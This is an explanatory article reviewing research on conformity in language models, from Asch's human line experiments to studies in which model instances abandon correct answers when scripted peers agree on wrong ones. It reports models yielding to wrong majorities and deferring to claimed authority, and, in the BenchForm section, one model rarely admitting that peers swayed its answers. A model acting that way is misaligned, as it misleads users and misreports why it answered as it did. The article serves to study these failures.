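# Conformity and deference among language-model instances in group deliberation

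## What is conformity, in people and in language models?

Conformity is a change in what someone says or does to match what several others say or do. Social psychologists have studied it in people since the early twentieth century, most famously in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a student heard a whole group misjudge the length of a line. Researchers now run similar experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers often have several of them work on the same problem and read each other's answers.

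In a simple hypothetical case of conformity, a language model is asked which of 51, 57, 59 and 87 is prime. It correctly answers 59, since the others are all divisible by three. A program then adds five answers of 57 to the conversation, attributes them to five other participants, and asks the model for a final answer. The model switches to 57, although nobody has offered an argument or a calculation to support it.

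An *instance* is one running conversation of a language model. Its *context* is the text it works from: the instructions, the question, its earlier replies, and anything else a user or program has added. The model uses this text to compute how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. Two instances of the same model are *copies*. They have identical weights (the numbers fixed by training), but each has its own context and no access to the other's. Copies can still disagree, because their contexts differ or because the model picks words partly at random.

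One instance usually influences another through a short program that pastes the first instance's reply into the second's context, under a label such as "Agent 2", and requests a new reply. The second instance receives only the text and the label, so it cannot directly check whether a copy of itself, a different model or a person wrote the text. A *peer* is any other agent, real or invented, whose answer an instance sees. Experimenters often invent peers so that they can decide exactly what the peers answer, much as Asch did with people.

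### Asch's line experiments

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and matched a line on one card to one of three lines on another, calling out their choices in seating order. All but one were confederates coached by the experimenter. The remaining student, the critical subject, sat next to last and so heard nearly everyone else answer first. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the critical trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line, which differed from the correct length by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. On the other six they answered correctly, to keep the subject's trust. They had instructions to speak firmly but not to argue.

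Asch had 37 students write down their judgements alone to find out how hard the task was without a group. They erred on 0.7 per cent of the critical comparisons. The 123 critical subjects, who faced a unanimous majority, erred on 36.8 per cent. These subjects varied widely, with 24 per cent never yielding and 27 per cent going with the majority on eight or more of the 12 trials. The median subject yielded three times.

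Other cited figures come from other versions of the study. *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951), a preliminary report, reported that 68 per cent of answers were correct, so participants yielded in about 32 per cent, and that 26 per cent of participants never yielded. The version in Asch's 1952 textbook used only seven critical trials out of 12, with some errors as small as a quarter of an inch.

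Critics also object to the emphasis of the standard summary, which is that roughly three quarters of the subjects yielded at least once. By the same count, 95 per cent defied the majority at least once. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a survey of textbooks in which sixteen gave the first figure and none gave the second. *Manufacturing Pessimism* makes a similar criticism, adding that the task was artificial and that subjects may have yielded out of honest uncertainty as well as fear of disapproval. The criticism is consistent with Asch's own reading, which stressed that most answers stayed correct and that the lines themselves had more influence than the group.

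Asch also varied the number of opponents from one to fifteen, as described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Subjects facing a single opponent answered correctly on nearly every trial. They gave wrong answers 13.6 per cent of the time against two opponents and 31.8 per cent of the time against three. Adding more opponents raised the error rate only slightly.

The majority's unanimity mattered more than its size. Asch gave some subjects an ally, either a second uninformed student or a confederate told to answer truthfully, and errors fell to a quarter of their rate under a unanimous majority. (*Rethinking conformity and imitation* gives a lower figure, reporting that participants went along with a non-unanimous majority only 5 per cent of the time.) An ally both breaks the unanimity and confirms the right answer. To separate these effects, Asch had a confederate name a different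 wrong line from the majority's. Subjects made fewer errors even though the dissenter was also wrong. When his line was nearer the truth than the majority's, the majority's effect shrank by about a third. When it was further off, errors dropped to 9 per cent, close to the rate with a truthful ally.

The protection depended on the dissenting ally continuing to dissent. In one variant, the ally answered truthfully for six trials, during which 18 of 27 subjects never yielded, and then joined the majority. Subjects immediately began yielding about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, claiming an appointment with the dean.

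Interviews after the sessions turned up several reasons for giving in. Some subjects had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

### How well the result has held up

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments with the line task, covering 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people yielded on 29 per cent of critical trials, with individual experiments ranging from none to 60 per cent. Strict replications, with Asch's own lines and live confederates, averaged 25 per cent, well below his 36.8 per cent. In the United States, where 97 of the experiments took place, conformity had declined since the 1950s. Conformity tended to be higher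 in countries with more collectivist values. Bond and Smith also compared three models of the effect of majority size, including a linear one, but the American data did not show which was best. Asch's finding that conformity levels off after three opponents is therefore less secure than his finding that groups sway people at all.

A recent replication found a conformity rate closer to the original study's. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) placed each student at the University of Bern among five confederates for ten comparisons, six of them critical, and analysed 202 participants. Those who received only a flat fee gave the wrong answer on 33 per cent of critical trials. Those who earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer did so on 25 per cent, so the small payment left most of the effect in place. Ordinary misjudgement may account for part of both figures,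 because the experiment had no group judging alone and several of its comparisons were deliberately hard.

### Evidence and acceptance

Asch's interviews suggest that people go along with a group for at least two kinds of reason. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) gave these their standard names in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. *Informational* influence is influence to accept what another says "as evidence about reality". *Normative* influence is influence to meet another's positive expectations, out of a wish to be accepted. In their example of information without social pressure, someone who judges one line longer than another may well change their mind after learning that a trusted measuring instrument found otherwise.

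To separate the two, they reran the line task on 101 students at New York University. In the face-to-face condition, three confederates answered aloud, as in Asch's experiment. In the anonymous condition, partitions separated the participants, who pressed buttons to answer and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices but that an accomplice controlled. A third condition kept the partitions and promised theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. In some versions, the students also wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's, either on a signed sheet for the experimenter or on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial. Everyone faced 24 critical trials, half with the lines in view and half from memory.

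| Condition in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment | Mean errors towards the majority, out of 24 | Share of critical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, with a group prize for accuracy | 12.47 | 52.0% |
| Face to face | 7.08 | 29.5% |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 24.7% |
| Anonymous, own answer first on an erasable pad | 3.90 | 16.3% |
| Face to face, own answer first on a signed sheet | 2.52 | 10.5% |
| Anonymous, own answer first on a signed sheet | 1.38 | 5.8% |

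The group prize rewarded accuracy but doubled the errors. Seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned, unprompted, an obligation to the others, which fits a normative explanation. Students who answered anonymously made fewer errors, but still more than people judging alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attribute the difference to informational influence. That credits informational influence with a little too much, since they also report that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous. Bond and Smith found no reliable difference between experiments in which the majority learned the subject's answer and those in which it did not, though only 14 of their 133 experiments kept the answer private. How much of Asch's effect was normative remains uncertain.

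Asch's subjects heard the majority before they had said anything, whereas the instance in the opening example had already answered 59, which is a common design in experiments on models. The nearest human counterpart is a student in the commitment experiments who wrote down an answer first, and such students yielded on roughly 6 to 16 per cent of trials. Comparing a model's rate of switching with Asch's 36.8 per cent would therefore make the model look less conformist than comparing it with the rate for these students.

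### What carries over to a model

Informational influence can be tested fairly directly in language models. An experimenter can ask a model the same question many times without peers and record how often it gives each answer, which measures its uncertainty more finely than is possible with a human participant. The experimenter can then vary how many peers disagree and how reliable the prompt makes them seem, or delete the instance's own first answer from the context to see whether commitment to it matters. The *no-peer control*, in which an instance reconsiders its answer without seeing anyone else's, corresponds to Asch's 37 solitary judges. Without this control, an experimenter could mistake a change for conformity when the request to reconsider would have caused it anyway.

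Normative influence is harder to identify. Within a single prompt, an instance has no reputation to lose and no colleagues to face the next day, but an experimenter can describe such stakes in words. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) identifies three factors to vary: whether the answer is public, whether others will evaluate it, and whether the relationship will continue. It also notes that many earlier experiments only counted how often answers changed after a majority had spoken, which does not show why they changed. A cleaner test holds the peers' answers fixed and changes only the description of the social setting. If the instance then switches more often, the peers' answers alone cannot explain the increase. The new description may still carry information, however, because a peer who will evaluate the answer sounds as if they know the subject. A positive result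 would also show only a pattern of behaviour, perhaps one learned from human writing, and not that the instance wishes to belong.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests conformity by having a model fill the blank in a sentence. The word that the model supplies most often stands for Asch's matching line, and other candidate words stand for the wrong lines. The prompt includes answers attributed to other participants. If these answers move the model towards a word that was already plausible for it, they may have settled a real uncertainty, which counts as informational influence. If they move it towards a word it never gave when answering freely, the paper treats the case as closer to normative influence. This second inference is weaker, because Deutsch and Gerard's measuring instrument could also lead someone to an answer they would never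 have reached alone, without any normative influence. A blank also may not have a correct answer, so the method measures departures from a model's usual answers, which are not necessarily mistakes.

Research on people also distinguishes compliance (agreeing in public while disagreeing in private) from internalisation (agreeing in both), a distinction Bond and Smith trace to the psychologist Leon Festinger. Asch could interview his subjects to find out which had happened. An instance can also explain why it switched, but it generates the explanation from the same context, including its peers' answers, so the explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

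### Conformity, deference, sycophancy and obedience

Four kinds of yielding can lead to the same wrong answer, so it helps to compare them using the same prime-number question and changing only the source of the pressure.

*Conformity* is changing one's answer to match what several peers say. For example, five participants write 57, and the instance changes its answer from 59 to 57. *Deference* is giving up one's own judgement for that of a particular source. For example, the prompt introduces a single peer as a professor of number theory, and the instance adopts that peer's answer of 57. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a view stated to it, even when it would otherwise answer differently. A sycophantic model agrees with a user who says "I'm fairly sure it's 57", although it answers 59 when nobody offers an opinion. *Obedience* is following an instruction. An instance told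 to "Put 57 in the answer box" does so, though it may note that 57 is three times nineteen.

These categories overlap in practice. A user who reports that five colleagues all chose 57 supplies both a majority and a stated opinion, so an experiment that uses only such prompts cannot show which of them changed the answer. Not all of these terms imply that the behavior is wrong. Deferring to an actual number theorist is usually sensible for someone who has not checked the arithmetic, and five independent calculations that agree on 57 would be a good reason to recheck an answer of 59.

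## How often does a model abandon a correct answer when its peers agree on a wrong one?

Published averages range from 13 to 71 per cent, depending mainly on which models took part and how hard they found the questions. The experiments follow the same basic plan. Researchers ask a model a set of questions without showing it any peer answers, and keep the questions it answers correctly. They then ask these questions again with wrong answers from invented peers in the prompt, and count how many of the model's answers become wrong.

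### Asch's classroom as a prompt

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts Asch's experiment into a short prompt. The prompt describes the model as one of several participants in an experiment, gives a question with answer options, and lists the other participants' answers, one per line. For the prime-number question, these lines would read "Participant 1: 57", "Participant 2: 57" and so on, and the prompt would end with a statement that it is the model's turn. Other studies use different wording. For example, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) calls the peers "other AI assistants" and varies their phrasing, with lines such as "I believe it is A" and "A is correct".

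The second run starts from a fresh context, so the instance that reads the peers' answers never sees the answer from the first run. No single instance changes its answer, since one copy answers correctly alone and another answers wrongly with the peers' answers in its context. Like Asch's critical subject, the second copy learns the group's answers before giving its own, so its rate should be compared with Asch's 36.8 per cent, not with the lower rates for students who had committed to an answer first.

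### The first measurements, 2024 and 2025

Zhu and colleagues tested small versions (7 to 9 billion parameters) of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. Each model answered after one to nine peers had all given the same wrong answer. Every model conformed to some extent. In the version of Llama 3 with the fullest results, conformity grew with the number of peers on all six question sets, which ranged from general knowledge to political opinions.

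In a control condition, the peers chose their answers at random instead of agreeing. Adding more of these peers hardly affected Llama 3's accuracy, but adding unanimous ones lowered it sharply, so the drop came from the agreement and not from the longer prompt. Zhu and colleagues also compared each model before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuned versions conformed less, which suggests that conformity is not simply a by-product of training models to be agreeable.

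Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models, some of them much larger, on a benchmark they called BenchForm. It contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning, and it uses six peers. Each question appears under five protocols:

- **Raw:** the model answers without peers.
- **Correct Guidance:** all six peers give the correct answer first.
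- **Wrong Guidance:** all six give the same wrong answer first, as in Asch's experiment.
- **Trust:** the peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer to the last one.
- **Doubt:** the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly, then give the correct answer to the last one.

The table shows the share of questions answered correctly under Raw that the model got wrong under three of the other protocols.

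| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all three columns conformity rates, but only the first two measure yielding to a wrong majority. Under Doubt, the peers answer the final question correctly, so a model that errs has departed from a correct majority. Llama3-70B's 69.9 per cent in that column measures such departures. Its rate of yielding to a wrong majority was 14.7 per cent when the peers had no history and 44.4 per cent under Trust, when they had answered five earlier questions correctly. With one earlier question, the Trust rate was 33.9 per cent, so a longer record of correct answers made the peers' wrong answer more persuasive.

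The same caution applies to BenchForm's test of majority size. The number of peers stayed at six, but some of them did the opposite of the majority on both the earlier questions and the last one. As the majority shrank from six to three, Llama3-70B's error rate under Doubt fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent, with an especially large drop when the first peer dissented. Under Doubt, the majority answers the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly, so the fall shows that Llama3-70B rejected a correct answer less often when fewer of its peers had been wrong before. Although this result resembles Asch's finding that people yield less to a divided group, it does not show how often a smaller wrong majority would have misled the model.

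Qwen2-72B was a partial exception. Its error rate rose from 30.0 to 39.9 per cent when the majority shrank from six to five. Weng and colleagues attribute the rise to the Trust protocol, but their table lists 30.0 per cent as the model's rate under the Doubt protocol, so it is unclear which protocol the figures describe.

They also asked two of the models to explain 514 answers in which the models had followed the others or, under Doubt, had answered incorrectly. Llama3-70B acknowledged the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260. The subjects who yielded in Asch's experiments also underestimated how often they had yielded, though none denied it as consistently as Qwen2-72B.

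### Models that are nearly perfect alone

A wrong answer under peer pressure is easier to interpret when the model can easily answer the question alone. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) therefore used visual tasks like Asch's. It tested 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that accept images and have 3 to 34 billion parameters. Each image showed a reference and two candidates, A and B, and the model had to pick the candidate that matched the reference in line length, colour or number of dots. The experiment used only images for which the model, when alone, gave the correct letter a probability of 1.

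Bellina and colleagues then added as many as ten wrong replies to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". The answer was a single letter, so they could read the probability of each option directly from the model. All the models shifted towards the group, and in some the probability of the wrong letter came close to 1. Human subjects in Asch's experiments were also nearly perfect alone, but they still gave the correct answer about two times in three against a large majority.

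Repetition may well contribute to conformity, since a model that reads a string of Bs is more likely to produce another B whoever wrote them, but it cannot be the whole explanation. When Bellina and colleagues kept the replies the same and changed only the description of the peers, models conformed more to scientists, judges and police officers than to unspecified participants, and less to children and chatbots. Most models also conformed more when the prompt said that the other participants would see their answer. This is the test for normative influence described earlier, and it has the same weakness.

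Later studies used harder and more varied questions. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), and SimpleQA (short-answer factual questions with no options). The table gives the average share of a model's correct answers that it changed to its peers' wrong answer.

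| Peers in the prompt | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

When models abandoned a correct MMLU answer in the face of four wrong peers, they switched to the peers' option 84 per cent of the time. If the longer prompt had merely confused them, they would have spread their errors across all three wrong options and matched the peers only about a third of the time. On SimpleQA, which offers no answer options, models that abandoned a correct answer gave exactly the peers' answer 88 per cent of the time.

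Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses made up about 12 per cent of the correct answers on MMLU and as many as 57 per cent on GPQA. They looked separately at correct answers that models kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, since these were less likely to be guesses. When four peers gave a wrong answer, models abandoned 14.7 per cent of these on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA. This filter also favours answers that models are less likely to change, whether or not they were guesses, so the rate for answers that were not guesses probably lies between these figures and those in the table.

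Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a lower average of 13.3 per cent, even with seven wrong peers. Their 12 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered nine sets of questions, including a text version of Asch's task that drew the lines as rows of equals signs. The smallest model yielded on 40.8 per cent of trials, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. The choice of models probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Soffer and colleagues tested only Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The four most conforming models in Hussain and Nielbo's set came from other families, and each gave up more than half of its correct MMLU answers.

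### One question asked a hundred times

Bellina and colleagues measured the probabilities of the model's answers directly. The other studies so far compare one answer per question with and without peers, and most have the model always choose its most probable answer. This can understate or exaggerate the influence of peers. If peers raise the probability of a wrong answer from 5 to 45 per cent, the most probable answer stays the same, so the experiment records no conformity. A much smaller rise, from 45 to 55 per cent, counts as a complete reversal.

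If a model picks its answers partly at random, as most chatbots do, its answer can also change by chance. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose alone between "loneliness" and "isolation" to complete a sentence about a new pupil, it picked "isolation" in 41 per cent of trials. If it first answered "loneliness" and was asked again, it would switch to "isolation" about 41 per cent of the time, even with no peers involved. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a single pair of answers whether a switch was due to chance or peer influence.

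*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, avoids both problems by asking each question a hundred times without peers and a hundred times with each group size. The six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were far more capable than those in the other studies. After filling the blanks in ten sentences freely, they chose among four options, and the peers, when present, all gave whichever of two target words the model had picked less often alone. The measure of conformity is the shift

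Δₙ = sₙ − s₀,

where s₀ is the share of trials in which the model chooses that word alone and sₙ is the share with *n* peers.

When the peers gave a word that the model had produced in at least 5 per cent of its free answers, the average shift was 22 percentage points with one peer and 49 with ten. When ten peers gave a word it had never produced, the shift was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 if it was somewhat similar, and zero if its meaning was clearly different.

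One of the sentences described a mountain view that motivated hikers. When GPT-6 Sol chose between "breathtaking" and "spectacular" on its own, it never picked "spectacular" in a hundred trials. It picked "spectacular" 9 times when one peer favoured it, 99 times when two did, and every time when five did. When the peers answered "obstructed", which makes the sentence nonsensical, the model never followed them. An experiment with a single group size would have missed the abrupt change between one peer and two.

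Repeated sampling also showed the opposite of conformity. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose "deserted" over "empty" to describe a gallery without visitors in 43 per cent of trials when it answered alone, but in 2 per cent when five peers had all chosen "deserted". Only two questions showed a significant fall of this kind, and an average over many questions would have hidden them.

The test with clearly wrong words, where the shift was zero, is probably the closest match to Asch's experiment, since his wrong lines were also visibly wrong. By this measure, the models resisted better than his students did. The larger shifts towards plausible words suggest that frontier models are vulnerable to wrong answers that resemble ones they might have given anyway.

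### How many peers it takes

Models differ most clearly from people in their response to a single opponent. Asch's subjects almost ignored one opponent, while three produced nearly the full effect. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one wrong peer produced about half of the effect of four on MMLU and about two thirds on GPQA. When the frontier models shifted towards words they already used, one peer likewise produced nearly half of the eventual shift. A person facing one opponent can reasonably suppose that either of them is mistaken, but a model seems to give a single contrary answer in its prompt more weight than this reasoning supports.

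The results for larger groups are less consistent. In most of the vision models that Bellina and colleagues tested, conformity kept growing up to ten peers, though in a few of the larger ones it levelled off after three or four, as reported in people. The frontier models levelled off at about five peers, and their average shifts changed by less than three points between five peers and ten. It is hard to say whether models in general differ from people in this respect, because Bond and Smith's review left the human plateau uncertain too.

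### When one peer dissents

In Asch's experiments, an ally who gave the correct answer cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level, and a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer also reduced them. Both kinds of peer help language models less reliably.

Hussain and Nielbo found that replacing one of four wrong peers with a correct one lowered conformity by about a third on MMLU and by less on the other two benchmarks. Part of this reduction may come from having three wrong peers instead of four. Bellina and colleagues report a stronger effect, with conformity falling markedly when a fifth of the replies were correct and almost disappearing when half were. Soffer and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from a correct ally with the same group label as the majority. When the majority and the ally both belonged to the model's own group, for example, the model conformed on 16.4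 per cent of trials, compared with 16.7 per cent without an ally.

The number of options may explain some of this disagreement. When there are only two, as in the visual tasks, every dissenter must give the correct answer, and an evenly split group supports both answers equally. Soffer and colleagues' design has one correct letter among six identical wrong ones, which is much weaker support for the correct answer.

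Evidence also conflicts on whether a dissenter who gives a wrong answer reduces conformity. Zhu and colleagues found that adding one peer with a different wrong answer did reduce it, especially in the models most prone to conform. Hussain and Nielbo tested more models and found that a wrong dissenter had no reliable effect on average and made 14 of the 23 models less likely to keep a correct MMLU answer. People feel less pressure to conform when anyone breaks the consensus, perhaps because disagreeing is then less embarrassing. Most of these models seem to need the dissenter to give the correct answer, and even that does not always help.

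### Difficulty and certainty

Every study that examined difficulty found more conformity on harder questions, as psychologists have found in people. In the colour-matching task, Bellina and colleagues made the wrong square increasingly similar to the reference, and conformity rose with the similarity (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match). Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between Llama 3's accuracy and its conformity. Hussain and Nielbo, averaging over 23 models, found −0.92. Lucky guesses probably make the last two correlations look stronger, because such guesses are more common in hard subjects and easy to overturn.

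Difficulty may matter because a model has no way to check its answer to a hard question. On SimpleQA, the models gave up 77.5 per cent of their correct answers when the answer was a number, but 59.8 per cent when it was a person's name. Asch's subjects could always check their answers by looking at the lines again.

Zhu and colleagues found that a model also conforms more on the particular questions it is unsure about, as we would expect if difficulty works through uncertainty. On MMLU, a model had given its original answer a higher probability on the questions where it never yielded, however many peers it faced. The frontier models' readiness to adopt words they already used also suggests that uncertainty increases conformity.

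Bellina and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that a model's confidence makes no consistent difference once difficulty is taken into account. Their result is only weak evidence against a role for uncertainty, because their design was poorly suited to detecting it. They had already discarded every image on which the model was unsure. They also measured confidence by the raw score the model gave the correct letter, although the model's preference depends on the gap between that score and the other letter's.

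### Larger models

Within a model family, larger models usually resist wrong peers better. Under BenchForm's Wrong Guidance protocol, the error rate fell from 95.3 per cent for Qwen2-7B to 28.9 per cent for Qwen2-72B, and from 61.1 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 14.7 per cent for Llama 3 70B. This improvement may level off, since Llama 3.1 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion.

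Hussain and Nielbo found almost no relationship across model families between conformity on MMLU and the number of parameters a model uses at a time, with a correlation of only 0.01. Microsoft's phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gave up 6.0 per cent of its correct answers on MMLU, while the Swiss model Apertus, with 70 billion, gave up 19.5 per cent. Accuracy predicted conformity better, with a correlation of −0.64. Larger models in the same family generally know more, which could explain why they seem to conform less. Resistance on one kind of question does not guarantee resistance on another. Yi-1.5-34B gave up only 1.8 per cent of its correct answers on MMLU, the lowest rate of any model, but 63.0 per cent on SimpleQA.

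### What the experiments leave out

The peers in all six studies are scripted, so they do not reply or change their minds, and they usually give only an answer. This makes the experiments easy to control, but peers in a working system would also give reasons, which could make a wrong answer more convincing or easier to recognize.

Multiple choice also makes conformity easier, because the wrong answer is already one of the options. The rate was still 71 per cent on SimpleQA, which has no options, but its questions were also harder, so the effect of the format alone is unknown. In most of the experiments, models had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues let their models reason first, average conformity fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent.

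Small changes in the peers' wording can matter as much as the number of peers. Zhu and colleagues found that confident peers were more persuasive than neutral ones. Hussain and Nielbo, however, found that four peers who said they were absolutely certain were less persuasive than four who simply stated their answer. The two teams used different models and phrasing, and Hussain and Nielbo tried only one template for each condition.

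Most of the measured rates also come from open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, several of them released in 2024. The one study of recent frontier models could not count correct answers that turned wrong, because it used sentences in which more than one word was acceptable. The most capable proprietary model with such a count in any of the six studies is GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. It lost 24.4 per cent of its correct BenchForm answers under Wrong Guidance.

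## Do peers mislead models more than they correct them?

Developers let instances read each other's answers in the hope that right answers will replace wrong ones, so it matters how often peers correct a model as well as how often they mislead it. An experiment in which every peer is wrong can measure only the harm. Two studies from June 2026 appear to disagree about which happens more easily. One found that peers mislead models much more easily than they correct them, while the other found that copies of a model adopt right answers somewhat more readily than wrong ones. The studies used different baselines and different kinds of panel, which explains much of the disagreement.

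### Harmful and beneficial revision

A *harmful revision* changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and a *beneficial revision* does the opposite. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) describes a harmful revision by the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Asked why an ice cube melts in someone's hand, the model correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. When told that three peers had chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer.

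If *a₀* is the first answer, *a₁* the final answer and *t* the correct one, the two rates are

harmful revision rate H = P(a₁ ≠ t | a₀ = t)

beneficial revision rate B = P(a₁ = t | a₀ ≠ t).

H is a share of the questions the instance first got right, and B is a share of those it first got wrong. An instance can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which increases the number of changed answers but doesn't affect accuracy.

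Because H and B have different denominators, equal rates do not cancel out. If the instance's first answers are right with probability *p*, reading its peers changes its accuracy by

(1 − p)B − pH.

If an instance starts out right 80 per cent of the time and abandons a tenth of its right answers after hearing from peers, it must correct 40 per cent of its wrong answers to keep the same accuracy. If it starts out right only 40 per cent of the time, it needs to correct about 7 per cent. The same susceptibility to peers can therefore lower accuracy on easy questions and raise it on hard ones.

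A change of answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. Hu points out that an instance can therefore distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones only as well as it can assess whether its first answer was right.

### Changes with no peers in view

Instances also change their answers when a user merely asks them to double-check. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) made this request to six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, without giving them new information. The models abandoned 10.3 per cent of their correct answers and fixed 7.6 per cent of their wrong ones. They always chose their most probable answer, so random sampling did not cause the changes. When Hu and Qu replaced the request with six neutral reminders, such as an instruction to review the question carefully, the models abandoned 19.7 per cent of their correct answers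 and fixed 9.6 per cent of their wrong ones.

The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o its earlier answers to 198 difficult science questions. The model changed 8.8 per cent of them when told to answer again and 16.7 per cent when told to reconsider.

Models differ even more in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. On questions on which copies of the same model had disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 per cent. When Qwen3-Plus could also see its peers' answers, it changed only 47.8 per cent. Someone who measured only this last figure might wrongly conclude that peers had made the model more likely to change its answers.

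A no-peer control measures this background rate. It works best when the instance starts from the same first answer and receives the same request as in the peer condition, but without the peers' text. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) extends this control to longer debates by giving the same copies as many rounds to reconsider as the debaters have.

### Six unanimous peers

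In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Each model answered alone, read six scripted replies such as "I am leaning toward (D)", and then answered again. Its first answer stayed in the context, so an instance that switched was reversing its own earlier answer.

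Qu and colleagues compared two unanimous panels of six peers with a mixed panel. In one unanimous panel all six peers gave the correct answer, and in the other all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed panel, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The table shows how much revision rates rose when a unanimous panel replaced the mixed one.

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed → all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed → all correct |
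|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% (+91.4) | 55.6% → 98.2% (+42.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% (+61.8) | 44.0% → 59.0% (+15.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% (+9.6) | 24.4% → 39.9% (+15.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% (+7.9) | 3.2% → 5.0% (+1.8) |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% (+47.3) | 32.7% → 51.5% (+18.8) |

On average, harmful revision rose by 47 percentage points and beneficial revision by 19. A regression that allowed for differences between models, tasks and questions gave a wider gap. Unanimous wrong peers multiplied the odds of a harmful revision by 28.5, while unanimous correct peers multiplied the odds of a beneficial one by 5.2. (The odds are the probability of a change divided by the probability of no change.)

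The average combines models that behaved very differently. Most of the gap comes from Qwen and Llama, and Qwen's beneficial revision rate reached 98.2 per cent, which left little room for it to rise further. In Mistral, beneficial revision rose more than harmful revision. Gemma seldom changed its answer, whether right or wrong, and accepted only one correction in twenty even when all six peers gave the right answer.

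Qu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the average gap. The peers gave answers without reasons, and a bare answer may be enough to make a model doubt a correct answer but not to help it solve a question it had missed. Questions that a model first gets wrong are also harder on average, which may limit how much peers can help.

Neither explanation is fully convincing. A model does not have to solve a multiple-choice question to copy the right letter, as Qwen's results show. Difficulty could also have the opposite effect, since in other experiments models followed their peers more on harder questions.

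Another result from Qu and colleagues holds difficulty fixed because it covers only questions that the models first answered wrongly. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 56.8 per cent of cases, only slightly more often than they switched to the correct answer when all six peers gave that.

### How the baseline changes the result

The baseline is a mixed panel rather than a no-peer control. It already helps an instance that starts out wrong, because three members give the correct answer and no wrong answer has more than one supporter. A unanimous correct panel therefore has less to add. The rate of beneficial revision was 32.7 per cent with the mixed panel, compared with 7.6 per cent when Hu and Qu merely asked the question again.

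Hu and Qu's experiment tests this directly, because it used the same pool of questions and included several baselines. Six named peers produced harmful revisions in 66.8 per cent of cases when they all gave the wrong answer, and beneficial revisions in 63.4 per cent when they all gave the correct one. The table shows these two figures minus each baseline.

| Baseline | Rise in harmful revision | Rise in beneficial revision |
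|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 56.5 points | 55.8 points |
| Six neutral reminders | 47.1 points | 53.8 points |
| Three correct peers and three wrong | 21.7 points | 47.2 points |

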